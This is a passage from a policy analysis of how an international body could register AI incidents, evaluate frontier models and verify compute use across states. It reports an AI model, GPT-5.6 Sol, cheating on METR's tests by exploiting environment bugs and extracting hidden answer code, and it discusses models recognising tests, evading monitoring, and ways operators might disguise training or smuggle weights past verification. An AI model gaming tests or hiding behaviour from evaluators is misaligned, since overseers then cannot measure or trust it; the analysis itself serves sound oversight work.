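
A body that only records facts requires less of states. UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body* reports that Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed the October letter, compares the proposal to independent investigations of air accidents, from which the whole industry learns. International aviation rules separate these investigations from questions of blame. According to Arab 48, Walsh also says that countries can share incident reports without adopting the same regulation. China and the United States could therefore both contribute even if they disagree on most other AI policy.

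The separation from blame matters because developers decide whether to report incidents, and a registry that punishes them for reporting may receive much less information. Suppose publicity about an incident costs a developer $10 million, and hiding one that later comes out costs it $40 million. The developer does better to report if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 25%. If each report also led to a $20 million fine, reporting would cost $30 million, and the developer would report only if it thought the chance was above 75%.

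The scientists want developers to be required to report incidents to the registry, but an international body without legal power cannot force them to. Each state could instead require its developers by law to report incidents, and fine those that hide them. The international body would then collect and publish the reports without deciding who was at fault.

Verdicts are more useful than factual reports when someone has to act at once. The conditional treaty includes a pause power because a report in six months is not much help if auditors find that a model in training is dangerous. But tests rarely support a confident verdict. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's own view that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also describe researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous capabilities is probably safe in that respect,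 but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. For instance, a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a novice make a weapon.

The proposals differ on who bears the burden of proof. Righetti looks for tests convincing enough to justify intervention, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence of safety. If a test were inconclusive, a body following Righetti would let training continue, while one following Miotti and Wasil would stop it. States would need to settle who bears the burden of proof before giving any body the power to judge.

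Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, makes the main objection to weak bodies. According to TechCentral, he argues that voluntary compliance produces "only a suggestion, not a standard", and that a process limited to the companies would let governments appear to be doing something. A narrow body could do harm if a developer advertised that it reports to an international registry and a minister cited the registry as a reason to delay legislation, even though no model had become safer.

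Wheeler contrasts such arrangements with the FATF and the Basel committee on banking, which he says succeeded because non-compliance carried real penalties. Neither can fine a country, but the FATF publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and governments and banks then make business with those countries slower and more expensive. This supports his point about penalties but suggests that a narrow body can rely on others to impose them, as ICAO does.

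ICAO's history also partly supports the pessimists, because its audits began about fifty years after its first standards, although by then governments had an organisation ready to do them. Frontier AI probably needs audits sooner than that. A founding treaty could shorten the wait by requiring each member's regulator to reply publicly to every serious finding within, say, 60 days. The regulator could still decide to do nothing, but it would have to explain why.

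## Can an outside body test a frontier model and trust the result?

Most of the proposed bodies, whether they recorded facts or gave verdicts, would depend on model tests at some point. Outside organisations already test frontier models for some developers, but the Council on Foreign Relations notes that companies grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. Evaluators can still learn a good deal this way about a model's capabilities, but it is much harder for them to establish that a model can't do something, which is what safety claims often assert.

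### From request to report

Suppose a government asks an international body whether a new model could help criminals break into company networks. The nearest thing to an agreed method comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the Network), which links national institutes that test AI. It issued its first guidance for outside evaluators, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), in July. An evaluation along those lines would go roughly as follows:

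1. The evaluators turn "cyber risk" into something they can measure, such as how often the model takes over a simulated company network without human help. They also write down what this measure leaves out.
2. They fix the model version. Two providers can run the same model with different settings and get different capabilities from it, so the evaluators record the version, the provider, the settings and whether the safeguards are on.
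3. The developer gives them access. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could query the final version and a "railfree" one, and read the reasoning text that the model writes before it answers.
4. They look for the instructions and settings that bring out the performance they want to measure, a process known as elicitation, and then run the tests. The Network suggests using 70–80% of the test items for this tuning and keeping the other 20–30% for the final measurement. If evaluators tune and measure on the same items, they may overstate what the model can do elsewhere.
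5. They score the results. A second language model often does the grading, so people need to check a representative sample of its decisions.
6. They publish the findings with a margin of error and keep full logs so that others can check them. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute favours openness about aims and methods, but would withhold details such as test data on weapons or ways around a model's safeguards.

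The Network's guidance covers only part of what an international body would need. It leaves out how to interpret results, as well as tests of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), attempts to break safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and tests of how a model tends to behave. The missing tests include most of those relevant to catastrophic risk. The Network plans to work on agents next.

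Time is another constraint. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Hassabis's proposed review would last up to 30 days, or about 21 business days, so it would reach that minimum only if developers submitted their models at the earliest date.

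### Four kinds of access

What evaluators can find out depends heavily on where the model runs and who controls the machine.

| Access | What evaluators can learn | What the developer risks | What the host state risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Remote interface** | How the model answers and acts, with or without its safeguards | Bad publicity, and misuse of the version without safeguards | Foreigners learning early what the model can do |
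| **Developer's premises** | Also the model's internal activity, the company's records, and whether the tested version is the one on sale | Trade secrets that inspectors see on site | Foreign inspectors close to strategic technology |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Also how the company handles incidents and uses unreleased models | Secrets that evaluators pick up over months | A lasting foreign presence in a strategic company |
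| **Custody of the weights** | Anything the evaluators have the skill and computing power to test, as often as they like | Theft of the model | A rival state obtaining the model |

With remote access, evaluators send questions to a model on the developer's servers. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, explain that AEF-1 treats open-ended questioning as the minimum and access to the model's internals as the ideal. They also cite research finding that questioning alone is insufficient for many rigorous audits. The developer can also record the evaluators' questions, and if it trains a later model on them, that model may score higher or appear safer without having changed meaningfully.

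On the developer's premises, evaluators could compare a digital fingerprint of the file they tested with a fingerprint of the file on the servers that customers use. This would help them detect whether the developer had submitted one model and sold another. The host could follow the "managed access" approach used in chemical inspections, giving evaluators a separate room and an agreed list of records. But the evaluators would still be using the developer's hardware, and would need a way to check that it was running what the developer claimed.

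Embedded evaluators work inside the company for longer. In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first such arrangement, which gives staff from the consulting firm Accenture access similar to that of employees. As NPR points out, Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools, and neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. METR makes the best argument for this kind of access. It says that without deep access to internal systems, a conventional test before release can't settle whether successive models are becoming safer or only better at evading the company's monitoring.

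Evaluators have the most freedom when they hold the model's weights, because they can retrain the model, remove its safeguards and keep their test questions secret. They also need enough computing power to run it, and NAAIMES warns that evaluators who host a model themselves are particularly likely to run it in a degraded state and underestimate its capabilities. Security is a bigger problem. The Council on Foreign Relations expects even an American body with early access to every frontier model to become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets, and a body that held the weights would be an even more valuable target.

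Evaluators also need strict standards for their own test environments. *AI Safety* (2026) attributes three of that year's containment failures to a configuration error that left machines connected to the internet during outside evaluations of Anthropic's models.

Testing on the developer's premises seems the best compromise for an international body checking most claims. The inspectors could confirm the model version and examine its internals, then leave without the weights. Remote access would be enough for simpler questions, such as whether a model refuses certain requests. Neither kind of access guarantees independence if the developer can end it. METR said in one report that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. The Council on Foreign Relations recommends tying companies' funding and model access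 together in agreements that last several years, so that a company can't quietly withdraw its funding or its access.

### What the joint tests found

The Network's institutes have published three joint testing exercises, starting with a pilot in November 2024 led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. The two that followed in 2025, one on multilingual testing and one on agents, are better evidence of whether several countries can produce a result together. Nine members took part in both: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

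| Test | Models | Tasks | Languages | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Multilingual safety**, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking | 10 | Singapore; Australia and Japan also ran one language each |
| **Agents: fraud and data leaks**, July 2025 | One closed and one open model, both unnamed | 156 per language | 9 | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations |
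| **Agents: hacking**, July 2025 | Two open models, both unnamed | 119 | Not a language test | Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia |

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable in the multilingual tests and 73.7% of the other's. The agents did much worse, behaving safely in about 46% and 23% of tasks on average, although those tests used different models and tasks.

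Singapore repeated some of the multilingual tests and judged the runs consistent enough to rely on one of them. The divergences appeared mainly in the scoring. A language model graded the answers, and each institute had people check the grades in the languages the institute knew. These reviewers disagreed with the automated grader on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. Most often, the tested model had opened with a warning but then given harmful information, and the grader had accepted the answer because of the warning.

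South Korea's four human reviewers also often disagreed with each other, and some changed their minds when they looked at the same answer again. The Canadian team found that a question meant to get the model to infringe T. S. Eliot's copyright no longer worked in Canada, where the copyright had expired. A global body would face many such cases, because an answer that helps someone break the law in one member state can be harmless in another.

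Scoring agents was harder still. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two automated graders disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. Some agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask for clarification. The human reviewers counted this as a failure, but some automated graders passed it because the agent had not finished the task.

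Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected some test results but not others. South Korea found that varying it had no significant effect on how safely a model behaved as an agent. In the hacking tests, a higher temperature reduced one model's success rate and left the other's unchanged. The findings don't conflict, because the models and tasks differed, but they make it risky for a standard to let each institute choose such settings.

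The exercises also show how little a country can check by taking part. Adan and colleagues find that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, and that neither Kenya nor Canada has any documented role in running one. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise and reviewed the answers in Kiswahili, but Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues can't tell whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles or had no alternative. Either way, an institute that only reviews answers has to trust another institute's word that they came from the stated model under the stated conditions. Friendly governments can accept that, but it would leave most of the distrust between Washington and Beijing in place.

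Smaller groups may find it easier to work as equals. Singapore and South Korea followed up the third exercise with a joint study of how agents leak data during 12 routine tasks. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which reports the results, credits all contributors equally.

### One model, three results

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on a single scoring rule. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

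METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup. By cheating, it means that a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
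|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

Suppose, for example, that a model makes 100 attempts at very long tasks. It solves 30 honestly, cheats on 40 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 30% if evaluators count cheating as failure, 50% (30 out of 60) if they discard the attempts in which it cheated, and 70% if they count cheating as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so these tasks are beyond the model's horizon under the first rule, exactly at it under the second, and well within it under the third.

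Each rule measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves while following instructions, which an employer might want to know. But if the body is worried about hacking, giving a model zero for breaking into the test environment would be misleading, because the model has demonstrated part of that capability. Discarding the attempts removed all of Sol's data for several of the most informative long tasks.

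Suppose a treaty required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 60 hours. Sol would be exempt under the first rule, even at the top of the confidence interval. It would probably be covered under the second, though with enormous uncertainty, and under the third its time horizon would be more than four times the limit. If the states had not chosen a rule beforehand, each would have reason to argue for the one that suited its own developers.

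METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still used the long-term trend and other test scores shared by OpenAI to conclude that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. That conclusion may well be right, but an international body could not rely on the developer's own scores without repeating at least some of the tests.

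An international standard would therefore have to settle several matters before anyone saw a result:

- what counts as cheating, who decides, and how it affects the score;
- which model version the evaluators test, with which tools, and with safeguards on or off;
- how many attempts the model gets, and how much computing power it may use on each;
- who grades the answers, and what happens when the graders disagree;
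- which results count as inconclusive, and whether they lead to more testing;
- what the developer may remove from the published report.

OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review concerned confidential information and did not change its conclusions. It also acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A treaty could let the developer remove only trade secrets and have a third party settle disputes about what qualifies.

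The Network's guidance already recommends writing down and approving the experiments before testing begins. States should set the rules in advance in the same way, but keep the test questions secret and replace them often, since developers could otherwise train their models on the questions. States would also need a procedure for changing rules that work badly, and any change should apply only to later evaluations.

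### Why a low score proves little

A model may fail a test because of the testers' approach rather than its own limits, and the number of attempts alone can change the result. In the joint hacking tests, each model had ten attempts at every task. On the easier of the two task sets, one model had mixed results on 45 of the 79 tasks, succeeding on some attempts and failing on others. An evaluator who gave it only one attempt per task would have missed many of the tasks it could complete.

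Evaluators who run only a few attempts can miss an ability that an attacker would find by trying more often. If a model succeeds at a particular attack 5% of the time, there is about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that it will fail all of ten independent attempts. A criminal who can let the model try 100 times has a 99.4% chance of at least one success. Ten failures out of ten are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to 26%. Running more attempts reduces this uncertainty but can't correct for poor elicitation, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how the model performs in the setup the evaluators chose.

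The inference is weaker still when a model recognises that it is being tested. During the joint tests in English, the agents showed at least seven times that they knew they were in a simulation. NAAIMES advises evaluators to report such remarks, but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that even complete access to the weights and training logs would not solve the problem.

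Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of new models have some dangerous tendency. A harmless model passes the test 95% of the time and a dangerous one 20% of the time. The chance that a model which passes is dangerous is then:

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 5%

If dangerous models never recognise that they are being tested, a pass cuts the risk that a model is dangerous from 20% to 5%. If they recognise the test half the time and always behave well when they do, 60% of them pass, and the risk after a pass is about 14%. If they always recognise it, they all pass and the risk is about 21%, so the test offers no reassurance, however carefully the evaluators carried it out.

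METR found it reassuring that Sol's cheating was so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. METR might worry more if future models misbehave much less in tests, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. Testing still has some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. An inspection body would need new evidence of this for each generation of models.

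The comparison with the IAEA is weakest on measurement. Nuclear inspectors can balance their accounts because plutonium that leaves one store has to go somewhere. Evaluators can't account for a model's capability this way, because its owner can copy the model any number of times and the same copy can do more with better tools. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) adds that testing the model alone is not enough, because people use applications built on top of it. Nobody has defined an equivalent for hacking ability of the IAEA's "significant quantity" of nuclear material, and evaluators can't state the measurement error of a test in which the model may be holding back.

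### Checking evidence without certifying safety

Even without solving these problems, an outside body could usefully confirm that a developer ran the tests it described, on the model it named, and that the results support the claim as worded. The Council on Foreign Relations recommends certifying developers' processes and monitoring continuously instead of testing one version once. It also wants any such body to admit that its early evaluations carry only provisional confidence.

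A developer might announce, "Our model is safe from misuse by hackers." An inspector can't check a claim that broad, so the body asks for a narrower one, such as that version 3.2, with its release safeguards on, completes fewer than 5% of the tasks in an agreed class of simulated break-ins.

As evidence, the developer submits the logs of 400 tasks. The model completed 8 of them, or 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 3.9%. If these figures are genuine, they support the claim. The inspectors confirm the model version, read a random sample of the logs and look for successes that the developer scored as failures. They also check how hard the developer tried to get the model to succeed, since a weak effort would produce the same low figure.

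Next, the body's own evaluators write 100 new tasks of the same kind and difficulty, which the developer has never seen, and choose their own instructions and tools. The model completes 4 of them. That is still below 5%, but the confidence interval runs from 1.1% to 9.9%. The result therefore does not contradict the claim, and the test is too small to confirm it. If the model kept succeeding 4% of the time, the evaluators would need roughly 1,500 tasks before the whole interval fell below 5%.

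The published report would give the claim, both sets of results, the intervals and the test conditions. It would also say that the claim concerns simulated networks, and that the evaluators can't rule out that the model recognised the simulation. Governments could then decide whether to ask for more tests or restrict the model. For sensitive subjects, the Council on Foreign Relations suggests three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. An international body would have trouble with the classified level, because states may not want to share the most dangerous findings with each other.

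Customers and ministers may read "verified" as "safe". A body that checks procedures can also approve a dangerous model whose developer followed every rule. Careful wording helps only a little, because few people read the conditions. An expiry rule would probably help more. A finding would lapse as soon as the developer changed the model's weights, tools or safeguards, and the developer could not cite it until the inspectors had checked the new version.

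## Can an outside body audit computing power without seeing the work?

An inspector can count the chips used to train a model, which is easier than showing what the model can't do. Frontier training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for months in buildings with large supplies of electricity and cooling. Because chips are physical objects, an auditor can account for them much as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium.

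Suppose a treaty requires states to declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP. With 30,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a run of that size takes:

10^26 / (30,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days

Training the model on 3,000 chips would take more than two and a half years, and by then it would probably be out of date. A state that wants to break the rule in secret therefore has to hide a lot of chips for months, or hide what its declared chips are doing.

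The narrow supply chain that Belfield's chip agreement relies on would also help an auditor. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC manufactures almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory used with them. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common AI chips, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. Most inspections would therefore take place in those two countries.

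### From the factory to the workload record

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out much of the basic plan for such an audit (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022). Combined with later proposals, it would go roughly as follows:

1. The body registers every new AI chip by serial number when it leaves the factory, and records each later sale. Owners report the chips they already have.
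2. Each state declares its data centres, with their chips, power supply and operators. States would probably ask to leave military sites off the list.
3. Inspectors confirm that the chips are there. They check a random sample of serial numbers, look for signs of tampering, and install cameras that would show chips leaving the building.
4. The operator keeps workload records of which chips did what and when, such as training a named model, answering customers' requests or standing idle. The hours have to add up to the total that the chips had available.
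5. The body compares a sample of these records with evidence that the operator can't easily fake, such as power measurements or a repeat of part of the training. It then asks whether the hours it can't confirm would be enough for a prohibited run.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think states could start physical inspections immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in. For hosts who don't want foreigners in their data centres, Shavit suggests sending a sample of chips to a neutral site. A chip's location could also be checked remotely by having servers in known places time how long it takes to answer, which limits how far away it can be. But the chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

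The register is weakest for chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities that hold them for only 15% of the total. Of the 4.5 million chips it could not trace to a company, it attributed 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. The 30,000 chips in the example would be less than 1% of that group.

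Smuggling adds to the problem. Gomes describes a network that used falsified shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Department of Justice broke it up. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 5,300 chips, or less than a fifth of what the example requires. Several such networks together might supply enough.

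*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared computing from showing that nobody has undeclared computing. It describes six largely independent "layers" of verification that could help with both. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These need little new technology and can cover undeclared sites, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

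### How many records to check

An auditor can check a random sample of workload records instead of all of them. If 5% of the records are false, each check has a 95% chance of picking an honest one, so the chance that 59 checks all pick honest records is 0.95^59, or about 5%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, whether there are ten thousand records or ten million.

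This assumes that the body recognises every false record it checks. If it recognises only half, it has about a 78% chance of detecting a false record with 59 checks, and needs 119 checks to get back to 95%.

Assuming that 5% of records are false may also understate the number of checks needed. If each record covers one chip for one day, the 96-day run would require about 2.9 million false records. That is 7.9% of a year's records for a state with 100,000 chips, where 37 checks are enough, but only 0.8% for a state with a million chips, where the body needs about 380. Because the same violation is harder to find in a larger fleet, the leading AI states would need the most checking.

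Several companies could also contribute a small share of their chips to one prohibited run, so that each company looks nearly honest by itself. Shavit proposes sampling all the world's chips as if they had a single owner. In his design, each chip saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory at random times, on average once every ten days. After 30 days, a chip that took part in a run has a 95% chance of holding at least one snapshot.

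He then estimates how many chips inspectors would have to sample to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. With 10 million chips worldwide, each capable of 3 × 10^15 operations per second, they would have to sample about 232,000 a year. If an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the body needs 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. There are now about twice as many chips as he assumed. If all of them could perform 3 × 10^15 operations per second, his formula would give about 470 inspectors for runs of about 10^25 FLOP, but fewer than 50 for runs above 10^26 FLOP.

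Staffing therefore seems manageable. It is less clear whether the body could trust a chip to save the snapshot, or could interpret the snapshot without learning the developer's secrets.

### What each method reveals

| Method | What it can show | What the body learns | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On-site inspection** | Whether declared chips are present | The layout of the site and its equipment | Usable now, with the host's consent |
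| **Remote sensing of power and heat** | Whether a large data centre exists | Its location and rough size | Usable now for large sites |
| **Power sensors on the chips' supply** | Whether chips are training a model or doing something else | The kind of work and its timing, and possibly more | Tested on single chips |
| **Partial re-running** | Whether a record matches the work | Little, if a trusted machine does the checking; otherwise data, code and weights | Pilot under construction |
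| **Hardware-enabled guarantees** | Whether a chip followed agreed rules | Only the agreed facts, if the security holds | Mostly designs |
| **Cryptographic commitments and proofs** | Whether the operator changed its data later, or ran a computation correctly | Very little | Commitments are standard; proofs of training are too slow at frontier scale |

Better technology lets the body audit computing power while seeing less of the work. Scher and Thiergart point out that states can also often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. An audit that began today would rely heavily on inspectors visiting data centres in person.

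Remote sensing requires no access to the site. Satellites can identify a data centre mainly by its cooling equipment, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable above about 10 megawatts, the power needed for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A single site with 30,000 chips would be well above that level. But a satellite image can't show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers.

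A sensor on a chip's power cable can often show what kind of work the chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the supply cable of one H200 chip and recorded the current in five-second samples while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its own training data. During training, a chip regularly pauses to update the model's weights, and the update leaves a recognisable pattern in the current.

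They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, testing the software on each disguise after it had learned only from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth it caught between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, until they added a rule aimed at the weight update, which raised this to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings from the chips themselves and found a similar gap, with about 98% accuracy overall but only 43% against the hardest disguise. Another weakness of chip readings is that they pass through software the operator controls.

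In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) taught software to recognise the declared work and flag anything else, rather than to recognise prohibited work, so inspectors don't need to anticipate every disguise. On one H200, the monitor found all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It failed when the reference recording was bad. If a declared activity was missing from the recording, the monitor usually raised constant alarms, which at least alerted the inspector to a problem. If the operator corrupted the recording, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising an alarm.

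The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate well, but at that rate 30,000 separate monitors would produce about 3,400 false alarms an hour. A body could perhaps react only when alarms come from thousands of chips at once, since a large training run uses many chips. Kimpson tested a single chip running a small model, so his experiment can't show whether this would work.

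Power measurements are much less useful for establishing how much computing took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from Nvidia's A100 chips to calculate the most hidden work that a power reading could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips perform some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. Applying all the extra restrictions they considered together, including re-running the declared work, reduced it to 5.9%. If that percentage held for a fleet of a million chips, the hidden work could equal the capacity of 59,000 chips, nearly twice what the 96-day run needs.

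Sensors can also reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which outsiders used similar physical signals to recover a model's structure and even its weights. Their detector worked almost as well when they kept only one measurement in 256, so a treaty could perhaps require coarse sensors. They did not test how well coarser measurements would protect the operator.

### Checking the work without reading it

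The most direct way to check a training record is to re-run part of the training. In Shavit's plan, the developer keeps a transcript of each run, with the data, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the model. The chip's snapshots leave behind hashes, short digital fingerprints that change if the snapshot's contents change but don't reveal those contents. The verifier starts from one intermediate version, repeats the training up to the next, and sees whether the result matches. A developer who invented a harmless transcript would have to make it lead to the same weights the chips had recorded, which Shavit thinks would be very difficult.

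Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier repeats only a sample. Suppose the developer divides the 10^26 FLOP run into 1,000 equal segments and the verifier repeats 59 of them. That takes 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 171 days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips. With 10,000 shorter segments, 59 checks would take about 17 days, but the developer would have to store ten times as many versions of the model. The verifier also has to tolerate small differences between the original and repeated results, because the same code on the same kind of chip doesn't always give identical results. If it tolerates too much, a dishonest developer could hide something.

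Re-running the work still requires access to it, because some machine has to process the developer's data, code and weights. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. In the process described in *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), the operator's hardware would produce cryptographic commitments, or fingerprints of the data and computations, during the work. The operator would later bring the original data to the neutral centre, where software would confirm that the data match the fingerprints, run the agreed tests and release only the results. Both governments could inspect the checking software beforehand, but they can't inspect what a human inspector will remember in the same way. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

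The fingerprints must cover everything important, or an operator could leave out the prohibited work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes putting a device on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light, would give the operator a copy of everything the verifier received, so the operator could check that no secrets had leaked.

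This would make it harder to get the results of secret work out of the building, but it would not stop the work itself. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a dishonest operator of a 200,000-chip cluster could still smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days by hiding it in ordinary-looking model outputs. Software that makes a model's outputs exactly repeatable would reduce how much data could be hidden this way. The scheme also assumes that inspectors have ruled out every other way of sending data from the site, including radio signals and power lines.

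Hardware-enabled guarantees would build some of the checking into the equipment. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers both new chips and additions to existing ones. A separate "guarantee processor" would sit with the AI chip inside a secure enclosure. It could save snapshots, compare the AI chip's memory with the declared workload, or control which other chips the AI chip connects to. Some enclosures would destroy the chip if someone tried to open them.

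In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. In late 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that tamper-resistant ways of reading a chip's activity still did not exist.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was carried out correctly, without revealing the data, so ideally an auditor would not need to re-run the work. In 2023 Shavit judged these methods too inefficient for frontier training. Kimpson and colleagues add that a "hollow" model can pass some proofs about inference with little computation, so even a valid proof may be weak evidence that the chips did the work their operator declared.

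### The 2026 prototypes

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running computations on a rack of H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

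Amodo's account gives neither results nor costs for the two projects. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with materials costing less than the labour. But they have tested parts of the design only in simulation. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists further questions, including whether manufacturers could make enough taps for the very heavy traffic between AI chips.

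Gargiulo and Kulp found that their four methods of disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69%. At those rates, the 96-day run would take between 134 and 314 days, which gives inspectors more time to find it. Even an imperfect detector can therefore be useful if evading it slows training substantially.

The most advanced demonstration involved commercial secrets. The nonprofit OpenMined worked with the British AI Security Institute and Anthropic to show that the parties could inspect code together and then run it on data they kept private from each other. It used confidential computing, a security feature of recent AI chips that keeps data hidden while the chip processes it. Harack thinks this is good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it to protect state secrets if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

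### When the same capability needs fewer chips

Better algorithms also make hidden training harder to find. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, as in the earlier example, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. A developer could then reach it with the same 30,000 chips in 11 days, or with about 3,300 chips in 96 days. The smaller cluster would need perhaps 3 megawatts, well below the level at which satellites can reliably detect a site. If the body lowered its threshold to keep covering that capability, it would have many more sites to find.

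Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of an audit to become unworkable as thresholds fall, while tracking new chips and watching declared ones remain feasible, though more expensive. They therefore answer the efficiency objection by proposing to control chips early, before small numbers of them matter. If every new chip goes into a monitored facility, the hidden stock can't grow and gradually becomes obsolete.

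This seems the best available reply, but nobody has tried to register the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider only technical feasibility, not sovereignty, and they exclude consumer graphics cards.

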